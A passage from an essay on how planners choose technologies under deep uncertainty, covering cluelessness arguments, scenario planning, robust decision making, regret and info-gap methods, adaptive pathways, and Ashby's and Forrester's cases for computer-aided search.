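The unforeseen effects are also unlikely to cancel out. If an act has 10,000 independent effects, each equally likely to be one unit good or one unit bad, the total will typically be about 80 units from zero. With a million effects, it will be about 800. A foreseeable benefit of one unit therefore rarely changes which act turns out better.

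Greaves accepts all this but argues that it shouldn't trouble someone who decides by expected value. For every story in which helping the woman leads to a future dictator, there is an equally plausible story in which not helping her does. The planner should give the two stories equal probability, so they cancel out in the comparison, even though the actual effects won't be equal. She calls this situation simple cluelessness.

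This reply depends on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to favour any of them. In its general form, the principle leads to contradictions. Someone who knows only that a book has a single-coloured cover could give red a probability of one half, by considering red and not red, or one tenth, by listing ten colours. Greaves argues that a restricted version must be right, because medical statistics and everyday judgements about coin tosses rely on one, but she admits that nobody knows how to state the restriction.

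In complex cluelessness, by contrast, there are specific reasons to think that one act will have better long-run effects and specific reasons to think it will have worse ones, with no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that gives out bed nets to protect children from malaria. Estimates of its benefits count the deaths it prevents, but saving children also changes the size of later populations. There are serious arguments both that this change is good and that it is bad, and its effect could be larger than the direct benefit. Because the arguments on the two sides are not symmetrical, we can't appeal to indifference to treat them as cancelling out.

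Greaves lists governments' large policy decisions among the complex cases, and most major technological choices clearly belong there too. A government considering whether to subsidise nuclear power has reasons to expect both long-run good, such as less warming, and long-run harm, such as more countries able to make weapons. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* rejects Greaves's distinction and concludes that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. The dispute matters little for the nuclear decision and others like it, because they are complex if any choice is.

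The government can represent such doubt with a set of probability assignments instead of a single one. The nuclear programme is worth having on some of these assignments and not on others, so the government needs a new rule for choosing. One possible rule permits any option that at least one assignment ranks best, but this allows almost anything. A stricter rule requires every assignment to rank the option best, and almost nothing passes. Greaves tentatively prefers to say that it is indeterminate which options are permissible. This describes the government's discomfort well but does not help it choose.

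### Can a planner ignore the far future?

In *Heuristics for clueless agents*, Thorstad and Mogensen (2020) accept for the sake of argument that an act's expected value depends mostly on its long-run effects. They distinguish what a person should do from how they should decide. It may be clear which way of deciding is sensible even if nobody can say which act is best.

They support this with three cases. Someone with a billion dollars to give away should gather a lot of evidence, compare many options, and build detailed models of their long-term effects. Someone with $500 should let a larger organisation decide, or do a quick version of the same analysis. Someone wondering whether to get out of bed should gather no evidence and consider only the next few hours, even though getting up could affect the distant future.

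Part of their justification is effort. A detailed model of how getting up will affect the next thousand years would take far longer than the decision deserves. The rest is statistical. The expected error of a predictive model has three parts:

expected error = irreducible error + bias² + variance

Bias is a tendency to be wrong in the same direction, and variance is how much the predictions change when someone fits the model to different data. Adding detail usually reduces bias but increases variance. Thorstad and Mogensen give the example of predicting how many miles a car will last. Its make and design are useful, but adding the driver's weight will tend to make the predictions worse, because the model will fit accidental patterns in the data. A model's avoidable error is the square of its bias plus its variance. A simple model with a bias of 3 and a variance of 4 therefore has an avoidable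 error of 9 + 4 = 13, while a complicated one with a bias of 1 and a variance of 20 has an avoidable error of 1 + 20 = 21, even though it includes more of the relevant factors.

In his online post *Why expect "heuristics" to be robust to unknown unknowns?*, the researcher Anthony DiGiovanni objects to this argument. He asks why a rule that works at a small scale should also work for effects that nobody has thought of, over very long periods. He considers people's intuitions about which procedures work in the long run extremely unreliable. He also thinks the trade-off between bias and variance is irrelevant when the problem is that the model leaves out important things. He offers these points as brief reactions, not as a full counterargument.

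His objection to the statistical argument is good. The formula describes errors on new cases from the same population as the data. A statistician can check a simple model of cars against other cars, but nobody has a sample of distant futures to check a simple rule for choosing technologies. Such a rule might have low variance and an enormous bias, and no available test would reveal the bias. Thorstad and Mogensen themselves list the lack of testing as a reason to distrust detailed long-term models, but simple rules are untested too.

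The argument from effort still holds, because it doesn't require the simple rule to be right about the far future. The person in bed can ignore the next thousand years because no amount of thinking that morning would improve the choice enough to justify the effort. The rule might well be wrong about the long run, but any alternative that the person could find with reasonable effort would be wrong too.

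Much technology policy resembles this case. A ministry choosing between two suppliers of electricity meters, or renewing a grant for slightly better insulation, has no particular reason to think its choice will change the course of history, so it can reasonably look only 10 or 20 years ahead. Such decisions are common, so past experience can help with them. *Clues for Consequentialists* (Burch-Brown, 2014) argues on statistical grounds that some patterns of action tend to have better consequences, which gives people good reason to follow strategies based on them. This argument is most convincing for common choices whose results appear within a few decades.

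The answer doesn't extend to choices that are rare, hard to reverse, or likely to have large long-run effects, such as whether to develop a new kind of weapon or release a self-spreading genetic change into wild mosquitoes. These are closer to the billion-dollar case, where Thorstad and Mogensen recommend detailed work on long-term effects. They say that decisions on this scale should be difficult, and that some paralysis may even be appropriate. The effort of analysis is also small compared with what is at stake, so it is a poor reason to stop early.

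More analysis may not settle such a choice. Buhler (2025), in *Brief notes on key limitations in Mogensen's Maximal Cluelessness*, complains that philosophers who write about cluelessness understate it by leaving out important considerations that nobody has discovered yet. This omission matters especially for a new technology, because nobody can list all its uses in advance. A government can at least study the long-run effects it has specific reasons to expect, and look for options that would do tolerably well in many futures. It should keep searching while the next study has a fair chance of changing the decision. If the studies stop changing the decision and the government still can't tell whether the long-run effects are good or bad, it has a reason to prefer options it can later reverse, but it has no grounds for assuming that those effects will be harmless.

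## What do planners do instead of searching everything?

Planners who cannot search every combination of choices and outcomes have to leave some out, and their methods differ mainly in which ones they leave out. An energy ministry deciding what to build over the next 30 years might list ten uncertain factors, such as the price of storage, the growth of demand and public support for nuclear power. If each can turn out high or low, there are 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possible futures before the ministry considers its own choices.

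### Scenario planning

Scenario planning cuts these futures to about four. A scenario describes how the present could lead to one possible future, without predicting that it will. Herman Kahn, the futurist whose 1967 list of innovations had such a mixed record, pioneered the method at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US military. *Scenario Planning and Nanotechnological Futures* (Farber and Lakhtakia, 2008) describes the method as a response to the limits of probability. Analysts had tried to optimise a single objective or to weight outcomes by their chances. Kahn, a physicist, understood this mathematics well, but there was no record of past nuclear wars from which to estimate the chances of one. Instead, he wrote out step by step how a war might come about and what each side could do along the way to prevent it.

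The oil company Shell turned the method into a business tool. In the 1960s it used a system called Unified Planning Machinery to forecast six years ahead, on the assumption that existing trends would continue. A separate forecasting exercise, which extended to 2000, made Shell's planners doubt that the oil market would stay predictable, and a group under Pierre Wack began to write scenarios.

Wack first looked for "pre-determined elements", the consequences of events that have already happened. After heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges, for example, anyone can predict high water downstream at Benares some days later. In the oil market, several exporting countries were already earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had good reason to leave oil in the ground. By early 1973 Wack's group had warned Shell's managers that exporters might hold back supply and drive the price up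 sharply. That October, Arab producers cut output and stopped shipments to the United States, and within months the price had roughly quadrupled.

Former Shell planners say the scenarios helped the company adjust faster than its rivals. One of them, Peter Schwartz, also credits scenarios with Shell's quick response when oil prices collapsed in the 1980s. These planners are not neutral, and one successful company's experience doesn't show how many others wrote scenarios that didn't help them.

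In Schwartz's procedure, a group starts from a decision it has to make, lists the factors that could affect that decision, and ranks them by importance and uncertainty. It usually builds its scenarios on the two highest-ranked factors. If the ministry chose the price of storage and public support for nuclear power, and each could be high or low, it would have four combinations. It would write a story with a memorable name for each, test its plans against all four stories, and list early signs that one of them was coming true.

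This leaves out 1,020 of the 1,024 futures. The other eight factors still appear in the stories, but planners give them whatever values suit each plot. The cut is this severe because managers could hardly use dozens of stories, even though language models can now draft them. The psychologist Gary Klein found that people's mental simulations usually involve no more than three variables and six steps.

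Lempert and colleagues, who developed a rival method, argue that any choice of a few scenarios is arbitrary and that scenario planning offers no systematic way to compare policies across them. They also note that people prefer stories about a single dramatic event, so scenario planning can easily miss a problem that builds up slowly.

### Striking out combinations

Morphological analysis removes combinations that contradict themselves. The astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed it in the 1940s and used it to list possible designs for jet engines. The planner lists the possible values of each factor, compares them two at a time, and discards every combination containing a pair that could not occur together.

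Suppose the ministry uses four factors with three values each. The main new source of electricity is nuclear, gas, or a mix of wind and solar. Storage is cheap, moderate or expensive. Demand falls, stays level or doubles. The carbon price is zero, low or high. This gives 3⁴, or 81, combinations.

| Pair struck out | Reason | Combinations removed | Combinations left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wind and solar, expensive storage | Supply would fail on calm nights | 9 | 72 |
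| Gas, high carbon price | Gas would cost too much | 9 | 63 |
| Nuclear, falling demand | Nobody would need new reactors | 9 | 54 |
| Cheap storage, falling demand | Cheap batteries would bring more electric cars | 5 | 49 |
| Nuclear, no carbon price | Gas would be cheaper | 6 | 43 |

The last two pairs each remove fewer than nine combinations because earlier strikes had already removed the others. The ministry has to judge 54 pairs to cover 81 combinations, which saves little work. But the saving grows quickly with the number of factors and values. With ten factors of four values each, 720 judgements cover more than a million combinations.

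A mistaken strike removes every future that contains the pair. France is a counterexample to the last strike in the table, even though that strike looks reasonable. It built most of its reactors without a carbon price, because oil had become expensive and the country had little fuel of its own. Checking pairs also misses contradictions that involve three factors at once, and the 43 futures that remain are still too many to write stories about.

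Cross-impact methods narrow the options further by testing whether a combination would last. In the version Theodore Gordon and Olaf Helmer devised in the 1960s, experts estimated how much each event would raise or lower the probability of the others. A later version uses scores instead, typically from −3 if one development strongly restrains another to +3 if it strongly promotes it.

In a simple example, storage is cheap or expensive, the carbon price is high or low, and the wind industry is large or small, which makes eight combinations. Cheap storage promotes a large wind industry by 2 points, and a high carbon price promotes it by 1. A large wind industry promotes cheap storage by 2, because it buys many batteries, and a high carbon price by 1, because it lobbies for one. Expensive storage, a low carbon price and a small wind industry have the opposite effects.

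The combination of cheap storage, a large wind industry and a low carbon price would not last. The wind industry scores 2 − 1 = 1, so it stays large and keeps storage cheap, but it also pushes the carbon price up. Only two of the eight combinations would last, one with cheap storage, a large wind industry and a high carbon price, and one with all three reversed.

The result depends on scores that are guesses. If the ministry decided that lobbying had no effect on the carbon price, four combinations would remain instead of two.

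### Robust decision making

In 1893 the American Press Association asked 74 writers what life would be like in the 1990s. One correctly expected most businesses to communicate by electric transmission, while another thought three hours would be a long day's work. Nobody at the time could have known which to believe. Lempert and colleagues conclude that planners should keep a large and varied set of futures and use a method called robust decision making to narrow the strategies to one that does reasonably well in nearly all of them.

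They demonstrated it on the problem of how the world economy could grow through the twenty-first century without ruining the environment. They began with 16 strategies. Each sped up the yearly fall in pollution per unit of economic output by 0, 1, 2 or 4 percentage points in rich countries, and by one of the same four amounts in poor ones. A simple computer model calculated how each strategy would turn out under many assumptions about growth, costs and the resilience of nature. The researchers scored the results on four criteria, because people disagree about how much weight to give the environment and the world's poor.

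A mild strategy, one extra percentage point everywhere, did well in the model's versions of three published scenarios, in which the world carries on much as before, descends into "barbarization", or adopts greener values. A planner who had only those scenarios might have settled on it. But the scenarios differed little in the model. The first two had the same underlying rate of economic growth, and their rates of pollution reduction differed by only half a percentage point. When the researchers varied the assumptions more widely, the mild strategy failed badly in many futures where growth outpaced the reduction in pollution. A crash effort worked in those futures but was wasteful in others. Each of the 16 strategies failed at least one of the criteria over a wide range of futures.

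The researchers therefore designed strategies that could adapt. One set a target that pollution per unit of output must not rise after 2010, whatever the cost. The computer searched for the future in which this strategy would do worst, and found one where reducing pollution in poor countries cost ten times as much as in the past and the target wrecked their economies. So the researchers revised the strategy and called the new version Safety Valve. It limited spending to 1% of national income and relaxed the target if that was not enough to meet it.

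Safety Valve did badly in 51 of 2,278 futures. In those 51, the best alternative on average was a looser target with no spending limit. Only then did the researchers bring in probabilities, to calculate how likely the 51 futures would have to be for the alternative to be the better choice. Each would have to be nearly ten times as likely as each of the other futures. Their combined probability would then be a little under 19%, compared with about 2% if all the futures were equally likely. A minister who cannot estimate that probability may still be able to judge whether it is above 19%.

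A group of RAND experts then tried to think of surprises that would defeat the strategy, such as an epidemic or a technological breakthrough. When the model included breakthroughs, the futures in which Safety Valve failed had to be only five times as likely as the others to justify choosing a different strategy. The researchers admit that with more time, or a more flexible model, the experts could have found a surprise that put the strategy in doubt.

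Later versions of the method use scenario discovery to describe where a strategy fails. Algorithms search for sets of conditions that may lead to unacceptable outcomes, as Bryant explains in *Supporting Robust Decisions with Classification and Data-Mining Algorithms*. Suppose a plan fails in 100 of 1,000 simulated futures. The algorithm might find that 80 of the failures are among the 110 futures in which demand grows by more than 3% a year and storage costs more than twice today's price. These two conditions cover 80% of the failures, and the plan fails in 73% of the futures that meet both. The ministry can then look for protection against that combination, such as a contract for imported power, and run the revised plan through the model again. *Adapt or Perish*, a review of planning methods, describes the last step as plotting how each policy would perform as the dangerous futures become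 more likely, and then choosing the most robust policy.

### A regret table

Robust decision making often compares strategies by regret. An option's regret in a given future is the gap between its payoff and that of the best available option. Suppose the ministry can develop a new type of reactor through a crash programme, a slow one, or a staged one that expands in steps. The table gives each programme's payoff in three futures, with its regret in brackets.

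| Programme | Demand is high | Demand is moderate | Demand collapses | Largest regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash | 100 (0) | 20 (20) | −60 (60) | 60 |
| Slow | 60 (40) | 40 (0) | 0 (0) | 40 |
| Staged | 80 (20) | 35 (5) | −10 (10) | 20 |

The staged programme is close to the best option in each of these futures, though never the best. Its largest regret is 20, so it is the choice under the rule of minimising the largest regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed around 1950. The ministry can apply this rule without probabilities.

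Now suppose an engineer points out that the only supplier of a key component might close in year five. By then the crash programme would have bought all its components and the slow one would have committed little money, but the staged one would be half built. The payoffs in this fourth future are −10 for the crash programme, −10 for the slow one and −100 for the staged one. The staged programme's largest regret rises to 90, while the crash programme's stays at 60 and the slow one's at 40. The slow programme now ranks first and the staged one last.

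The rule gives this result however unlikely the supplier's closure is. If the first three futures are equally likely, the staged programme has a higher expected payoff than the slow one as long as the chance of closure is below about 1.8%. A ministry that thought the chance was one in 1,000 would be unwise to base its choice on the closure, but leaving any future out of the comparison means treating it as impossible.

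Oddly, adding a losing option can also change which option wins. For example, an energy-saving programme that pays 0, 0 and 35 in the first three futures has a largest regret of 100, so the rule would never choose it. But adding it raises the best possible payoff from 0 to 35 when demand collapses, which increases the staged programme's largest regret to 45. The slow programme's largest regret stays at 40, so it now wins.

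Lempert and colleagues mention other faults that Savage himself described. For example, members of a group can manipulate the result by lying about how much weight they give to different futures. Because of such faults, Lempert and colleagues do not apply the rule mechanically. They look for strategies with small regret across most futures, then tell decision-makers where the chosen strategy would fail.

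### Info-gap theory

The engineer Yakov Ben-Haim developed info-gap theory for planners who can make a best guess but can't assign probabilities. The planner decides what result would be good enough, works out how wrong the guess could be before each option fell short of that result, and chooses the option that tolerates the largest error.

Suppose the ministry's best guess is that storage will cost 50 a unit. If the actual cost is x, programme A is worth 100 − x and programme B is worth 60 − 0.4x. At the best guess, A is worth 50 and B 40. If the ministry needs at least 20, A is good enough up to a cost of 80, which is 30 above the guess, and B is good enough up to 100, which is 50 above it, so B is more robust. If the ministry needs at least 35, A is good enough up to 15 above the guess and B only up to 12.5, so A is more robust. The ministry therefore has to decide how much it needs before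 it can use the method to rank the programmes.

This saves a lot of searching, because the planner can stop at the nearest failure and ignore everything beyond it. The operations researcher Moshe Sniedovich objects that the ignored part may be the part that matters. Under deep uncertainty, the best guess could be badly wrong, and testing the area around a bad guess reveals little about the rest. Suppose a third programme is good enough at every cost from 55 to 300, but not at 50. Under info-gap theory its robustness is zero, even though it would do well over most of the range.

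Defenders of the method can reply that planners have to start somewhere, and that it helps to know how much error a plan can stand. That is a good reason to use the method when the starting guess rests on solid evidence, such as engineering tests of a bridge. The argument is weak for the price of storage in 30 years, and planners should search the whole range of possible prices.

Sniedovich also argues that info-gap theory is just a form of maximin, the old rule of choosing the option with the best worst case. This objection is less serious for planners than his point about the best guess, because it would show only that the theory is less original than it seemed.

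### Adaptive pathways

The methods so far compare complete strategies. Adaptive pathways shrink the tree by postponing decisions. The planner chooses what to do first, prepares some later options, and decides in advance what would justify switching.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) bases its planning method on tipping points, the conditions under which an action no longer meets its objectives. A sea wall, for example, might be high enough only until the sea has risen by half a metre. The planner runs many scenarios to estimate when the tipping point could be reached, and this estimate is the action's "sell-by date". It need only be roughly right, such as about 50 years from now, with 40 at the earliest and 60 at the latest.

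The planner then draws a map like a metro map, with each action as a line and each tipping point as a station where the planner has to change lines. In one illustration, current policy starts to miss its targets after four years, and planners can choose from four actions. Actions A and D would work for the rest of the century, as would C in every scenario but one, while B would last only about five more years. The map has nine routes. Choosing any of the four actions every ten years for a century would give 4¹⁰, or more than a million, sequences. The map has far fewer because planners change course only when an action stops working.

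Haasnoot and colleagues tried the method on the IJsselmeer, a large Dutch lake that stores fresh water for dry summers. Climate change and a rise in sea level of 35 to 85 centimetres by 2100 could bring floods and water shortages. The team estimated that the current arrangements would probably last about 30 years, and that improving them would add about ten more.

After that, one way to prevent floods would be to let the lake rise with the sea, so that surplus water could still drain out by gravity. This would require higher dikes, but it would also store more water for the summer. Another way would be to keep the lake at its present level and install large pumps, which would rule out storing extra water by raising the lake. Planners can see such conflicts on the map before they build anything.

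An adaptive plan also specifies what to monitor and which values should trigger a change. The plan works only if the warning comes early enough. If new dikes take 15 years to build and measurements show the need for them only 10 years ahead, the ministry will start too late. Planners who postpone a decision may also never make it. Lempert and colleagues warn that politicians can pretend to be adaptive in order to put off hard choices or leave them to somebody else.

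### Collingridge's dilemma and the cost of reversibility

Planners cannot always wait for more information, because a technology may become harder to change as they wait. David Collingridge described this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). While a technology is new, society can easily change it but cannot foresee its effects. By the time the effects are clear, so many people and businesses depend on it that change is slow and expensive. One of his examples was a British royal commission of the early 1900s, which thought the car's most serious problem was the dust it raised from untarred roads. Later generations discovered worse problems only after towns had been built around the car.

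Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that would remain easy to correct. He did not think better forecasting would solve the dilemma. As Haasnoot and colleagues summarise his advice, people who do not know the possible side effects should keep decisions correctable, monitor the effects extensively and stay flexible. A ministry that followed this advice might prefer many small power stations to a few huge ones, because it could stop building if the first few disappointed. It would also keep some alternatives in use so that it could switch to them.

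Such caution gives a worse result when all goes well. In the regret table, the staged programme does 20 worse than the crash programme if demand is high and 50 better if demand collapses. If those are the only two possibilities, the ministry should choose the crash programme if it thinks the probability of high demand is above 5/7, or about 71%. Flexibility is worthwhile when the planner is quite unsure, but it may not be when the planner has good evidence that things will go well.

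The table does not show some other costs. Small plants may forgo savings that come only with size. Companies may refuse to invest in a technology if they expect the government to drop it, or demand a higher return for the risk. Keeping alternatives available means paying engineers to maintain systems that may never be needed. Lempert and colleagues also acknowledge that commitment can be useful, because a reputation for inflexibility can force others to make concessions.

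Some choices offer no reversible option. A country that delays replacing its coal plants keeps its freedom to choose among new technologies, but the carbon dioxide it emits in the meantime will warm the planet for centuries. The planner has to decide which irreversible effect matters more. Collingridge's advice is most useful where a correctable version of a technology exists and costs only a little more.

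### Rules of thumb for institutions

Robust decision making, info-gap theory and scenario planning all leave out information that expected utility theory would use. Thorstad argues in *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics* that this is not a defect, because the methods are heuristics, rules that give a usable answer without examining every path. He separates the question of which choice is right from that of how to decide, as he does in his work with Mogensen on the far future.

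Researchers who study companies have mostly found rules that apply narrowly. For example, the technology company Cisco had a rule that a firm it acquired should have no more than 75 employees, at least 75% of them engineers, which would not help a restaurant chain. Individuals have more general heuristics, such as satisficing, which means choosing an option that is good enough, but these do not always suit institutions. One shopper can easily decide whether an apple is good enough, while a committee may argue for months about whether an energy system is. Institutions also tend to face higher stakes and have more staff and computers, so they can use a more elaborate procedure. Thorstad proposes methods for deep uncertainty as general procedures that suit institutions.

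He argues that calculating expected utility may be a poor way for an institution to make decisions. London's planners, for instance, had to decide how to improve the city's flood defences for the next century. Walls that were too low would risk floods, and walls that were too high would waste billions of pounds. A full probability model of the Thames estuary in 2100 would be extremely expensive and might fit accidental patterns in sparse data. The planners supplemented the traditional calculations with methods for deep uncertainty.

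Thorstad has a similar answer to the complaint that these methods only repackage old rules such as maximin. The old rules apply only once the options and possible futures have been set out. The newer methods also guide the earlier work, including how to build a model, whom to consult and when to look for new options. Safety Valve, the strategy that did best, came mostly from this earlier work. It was not among the original 16, and the researchers invented it only after seeing how the others failed.

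The argument shows that an institution can use these methods without rejecting expected utility theory. Whether it should use them depends on how well they work, and Thorstad gives less support for the claim that they work well. He points out that they were developed for the problems institutions face, as scenario planning was at Shell, and compares this to the way evolution shaped individuals' heuristics. But those heuristics evolved over a huge number of decisions, whereas institutions have used these methods for only a few decades, often on plans whose results are not yet known.

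### Do these methods improve decisions?

The evidence is limited, partly because the plans take so long to play out. Haasnoot and colleagues quote the planning researcher James Dewar and his co-authors, who wrote in 1993 that nothing done in the short term can "prove" that a planning method works. Watching one plan for decades wouldn't prove it either, unless somebody carried out a rival plan in parallel, and the Netherlands can't manage the same lake in two ways at once.

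Psychologists have tested how scenarios affect people's judgement, with mixed results. People tend to be overconfident when they estimate uncertain quantities, and give ranges that are too narrow. Paul Schoemaker reported in 1993 that students gave wider ranges after working with several scenarios, which suggests the exercise can reduce overconfidence.

But a vivid story can make an event seem more likely than it is. In 1982 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters for the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations the following year. They asked another group for the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then break off relations. The second group gave a higher estimate on average, although the longer story cannot be more probable than one of its parts. A planning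 team that writes one detailed scenario may therefore believe in it too strongly. Writing several conflicting scenarios gives some protection, provided the team takes all of them seriously.

*Evaluating simulation-derived scenarios for effective decision support* (Parker, Srinivasan and colleagues, 2015) assesses scenario discovery using behavioural experiments and interviews with decision-makers. Because the method relies on computer models, it is important that people understand the results and use them sensibly. Such studies can test this, but not whether the resulting power stations or flood defences will serve people well in 2060.

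Researchers can also compare methods on the same simulated problem, without waiting for real outcomes. Such comparisons are rare, according to Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), who compared robust decision making with adaptive pathways on an invented stretch of river based on the Rhine delta. But the researchers choose the simulation, so a method may do well because it suits the kinds of surprise they included.

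People still write scenarios despite the lack of proof. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, found 59 papers since 2015 that used scenarios to explore the future of new computing technologies. The number of papers rose from about two a year in 2015–2020 to 15 in 2024, and 21 of the 59 were mainly about AI. Many of the researchers wanted to learn what people value or to provoke ethical reflection. Scenarios can serve those purposes even if they do not improve predictions, because people who discuss several futures may discover that they disagree about which would be good.

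The best support for testing a plan against many futures is that such tests have exposed weaknesses that a few scenarios missed. The mild pollution strategy did well in all three published scenarios but failed when Lempert and colleagues tried more. The model was simple, so this does not show that the strategy would fail in reality. But it does show that testing more scenarios can reveal a weakness before a planner spends any money on the strategy.

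## What is the case for handing the search to machines?

To find a pollution strategy, Lempert and colleagues used a computer to trace each strategy through a wide range of futures, but people thought up the strategies, including Safety Valve. Other writers would give machines more of the work. They differ over whether machines should find options, trace consequences, or decide what to test first.

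### Ashby's intelligence amplifier

In 1956 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby argued that a machine could amplify intelligence as an engine amplifies muscle. He was a pioneer of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. He reasoned that solving a problem means selecting the right item from a set. Someone working out how many apples John has in his sack, for example, has to pick one number out of all the possible numbers. Ashby found it hard to think of a problem that didn't have this form. If he was right, anything that increases the power to select also increases the power to solve problems.

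Ashby measured selection in bits, where one bit is a choice between two equally likely possibilities. Suppose someone keeps a water bath at a steady temperature by correcting it 100 times a day. Each correction is a choice between warming and cooling, so a year's corrections take 36,500 bits. Designing a thermostat to make them might take only 1,000 bits, so over the year the owner gets about 36 times as much selection as went into the design. The extra selection comes from the bath, because the thermostat measures its temperature directly. Similarly, a crane driver only moves a lever, and the fuel supplies the power to lift the load.

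A designer can build a machine that finds answers the designer does not know. Krippendorff's *Intelligence Amplification* describes Ashby's amplifier as two connected parts. One generates possible courses of action, and the other selects among them using a criterion that comes from outside the machine. The process stops when an option meets the criterion. A chess program limited to good moves its designer has listed can play no better than the designer, but one that works out moves for itself can overtake the designer, even though a person still supplies the criterion.

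Ashby also explained how such a machine could cope with a huge number of possibilities. He imagined looking for one particular atom among the 10⁷³ or so in the visible universe. A searcher who checked atoms one at a time, at a million a second, would in practice never finish. But a searcher who could ask which half of the universe held the atom, then which half of that half, and so on, would need about 243 questions, or just over four minutes at one question a second.

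This method works only if a single test can rule out a whole group of possibilities. Designers can often arrange this by splitting a problem into parts, for example by choosing a wind turbine's gearbox separately from its paint. Ashby thought most systems on Earth split up this way. The consequences of a major technology are harder to separate, because its effects on prices, jobs and politics influence one another.

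The main objection to Ashby's argument is that the selection can be no better than the criterion and the test. Generating options is easy. TIME's *Science* quotes Ashby's remark that any random sequence, if long enough, "will contain all the answers", but it will also contain all the wrong ones. Suppose one design in a million is good, and a test passes every good design but also one bad design in a thousand. The first design to pass has only about a 0.1% chance of being good. Generating designs a thousand times faster wouldn't change that chance, but a test that passed only one bad design in ten million would raise it to about 91%.

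In *What is an intelligent machine?*, Ashby accepted that people and computers alike can select better than chance only by receiving and processing information. A thermostat constantly receives information from the water it regulates, but a machine that chooses an energy system for 2060 receives none from 2060, so it has to rely on a model of how the world will change.

### Forrester's case for computer models

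Jay Forrester, the MIT engineer whose ideas lay behind the beer game, wanted computers to take over tracing consequences. In *Counterintuitive Behavior of Social Systems* (1971), he argued that evolution has not equipped people to understand systems with many feedback loops, which are chains of effects that lead back to their starting point. For example, a larger population has more children, which makes it larger still.

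Forrester pointed out that everyone who makes a decision already uses a model. A minister's model is a mental picture of the economy, usually a vague one that shifts during a conversation. When Forrester studied troubled companies, he found that people described their own policies fairly accurately but were wrong about what those policies would do together. He put their descriptions into a computer model, and in many cases it produced the same troubles that the company blamed on outside forces. He concluded that people should supply the assumptions and let a computer work out what follows from them.

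He applied the method to cities, and then to the whole world. In July 1970 MIT held a conference for the Club of Rome, a private group of about 100 people who were worried about global problems. The model Forrester prepared for it tracked five quantities: population, capital investment, the capital devoted to agriculture, natural resources and pollution. At each step, the computer used the current levels to calculate what would flow in and out, such as births and deaths. It then updated the levels and repeated the calculation. The equation for deaths had roughly this form:

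deaths = population × normal death rate × pollution effect × food effect × …

Forrester assumed that pollution would double the death rate if it reached 20 times its 1970 level, and multiply the death rate by 10 if it reached 60 times its 1970 level. If 20 people in every thousand would normally die in a year, 40 would die in the first case and 200 in the second, before counting the effect of any change in the food supply.

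The simulation began in 1900, and Forrester adjusted it until its curves passed through the estimated conditions of 1970. He then changed some of the settings from 1970 onwards to see what would happen.

| Change to the settings in 1970 | Projection |
| --- | --- |
| None | Falling resources help to stop population growth by about 2020, and population then gradually declines |
| Resource use cut by 75% | Population peaks in 2030, then falls to a sixth of its peak within 20 years because of pollution |
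| Capital accumulation raised by 20% | A pollution crisis comes before resources run out |
| Capital accumulation raised by 20%, birth rate halved | Quality of life rises for 30 years, but the pollution crisis comes at about the same time |
| Investment cut by 40%, birth rate and pollution by 50%, resource use by 75%, food production by 20% | Population stabilises and quality of life rises by about 50% |

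The second row shows why Forrester distrusted intuition. In the model, using fewer resources lets industry grow until pollution causes something worse than a resource shortage, even though the change looks like an obvious improvement. The computer could test a change like this in a few minutes, at negligible cost.

### The dispute over the world model

Works in Progress' *Magical systems thinking* argues that later data contradict the model. The world economy is about five times as large as in 1970, adjusted for inflation. Forest cover across Asia, Europe and North America has grown by 2.6% since 1990. The death rate from air pollution fell from 185 per 100,000 people in 1990 to 100 in 2021.

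The article credits Forrester with an earlier success at a General Electric refrigerator factory in Kentucky that kept swinging between shortage and glut. He based production on longer-term sales instead of the latest orders, and the swings became smaller. But the article holds that a four-stage supply chain under one management is about the most such analysis can handle. In larger systems, people make their own plans, form political groups and resist change.

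The run with no changes was clearly wrong, since world population did not stop growing around 2020. The other runs are harder to judge. In the run with lower resource use, population and capital grow until a crisis around 2030, so economic growth up to now doesn't contradict it. The fall in deaths from air pollution counts against it, although carbon dioxide, which some researchers use as a measure of overall pollution, is still building up.

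Defenders have mostly tested World3, a more detailed model based on Forrester's. A team at MIT used it for *The Limits to Growth* (1972) and has updated it since. *Update to Limits to Growth* (Branderhorst, 2020) compared recent data with four scenarios from the latest version. Two fitted best. One assumes twice the natural resources of the standard scenario and ends in a collapse caused by pollution, while the other assumes very rapid technological progress and ends in a milder decline. The scenario in which society deliberately stabilises fitted worst.

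Branderhorst acknowledged that a few more years of data could overturn this ranking, because several of the variables do not differ much between scenarios until after 2020. The data could not show whether the world was heading for a sharp decline or a moderate one.

Nebel, Kling and colleagues refitted World3 to data from the past 50 years in *Recalibration of limits to growth* (2023). Their program repeatedly adjusted 35 of the model's parameters and kept the values that reduced the overall error. The refitted model had 18% less error than the standard scenario. Its typical error for population was about 2%, but its typical error in the yearly change in food per person was larger than the average yearly change. The model still showed growth followed by collapse in the coming decade, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

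These comparisons are weak evidence that a collapse is coming. Many models would fit 50 years of mostly steady growth, but the dispute is about whether that growth will end. The refitted model collapses largely because its equations include limits on land and resources, which changing the parameters did not remove.

Defenders also reply that the scenarios were never meant as exact predictions. Nebel and colleagues say that the *Limits to Growth* team always stressed this. In a comment on the Works in Progress article, a former student of Forrester's says that Forrester stressed it too, and recalls him saying that the model could not represent price signals properly. Economists have long considered this a serious omission, because when a resource becomes scarce its price rises, which encourages people to use less of it and look for substitutes.

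Even if the scenarios are not predictions, they can show how solving one problem may create another. But a government can't safely use them to choose between policies unless it has reason to believe the model's results. The choice of scenarios may also involve a value judgement. *The Limits to Growth and Cold War Political Economy* (2026) argues that World3's design ranks paths of development, since every path based on growth, capitalist or socialist, leads to collapse.

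Forrester's argument holds in a narrower form. His computer correctly worked out what his assumptions implied, which few people could have done unaided, but the assumptions were the problem. He had warned that a model is only as good as the expertise behind it. He also believed that people usually know enough about how a system is built and lack only the ability to work out how it will behave. That was roughly true of the refrigerator factory, but not of the world economy.

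### Ranking candidates for testing

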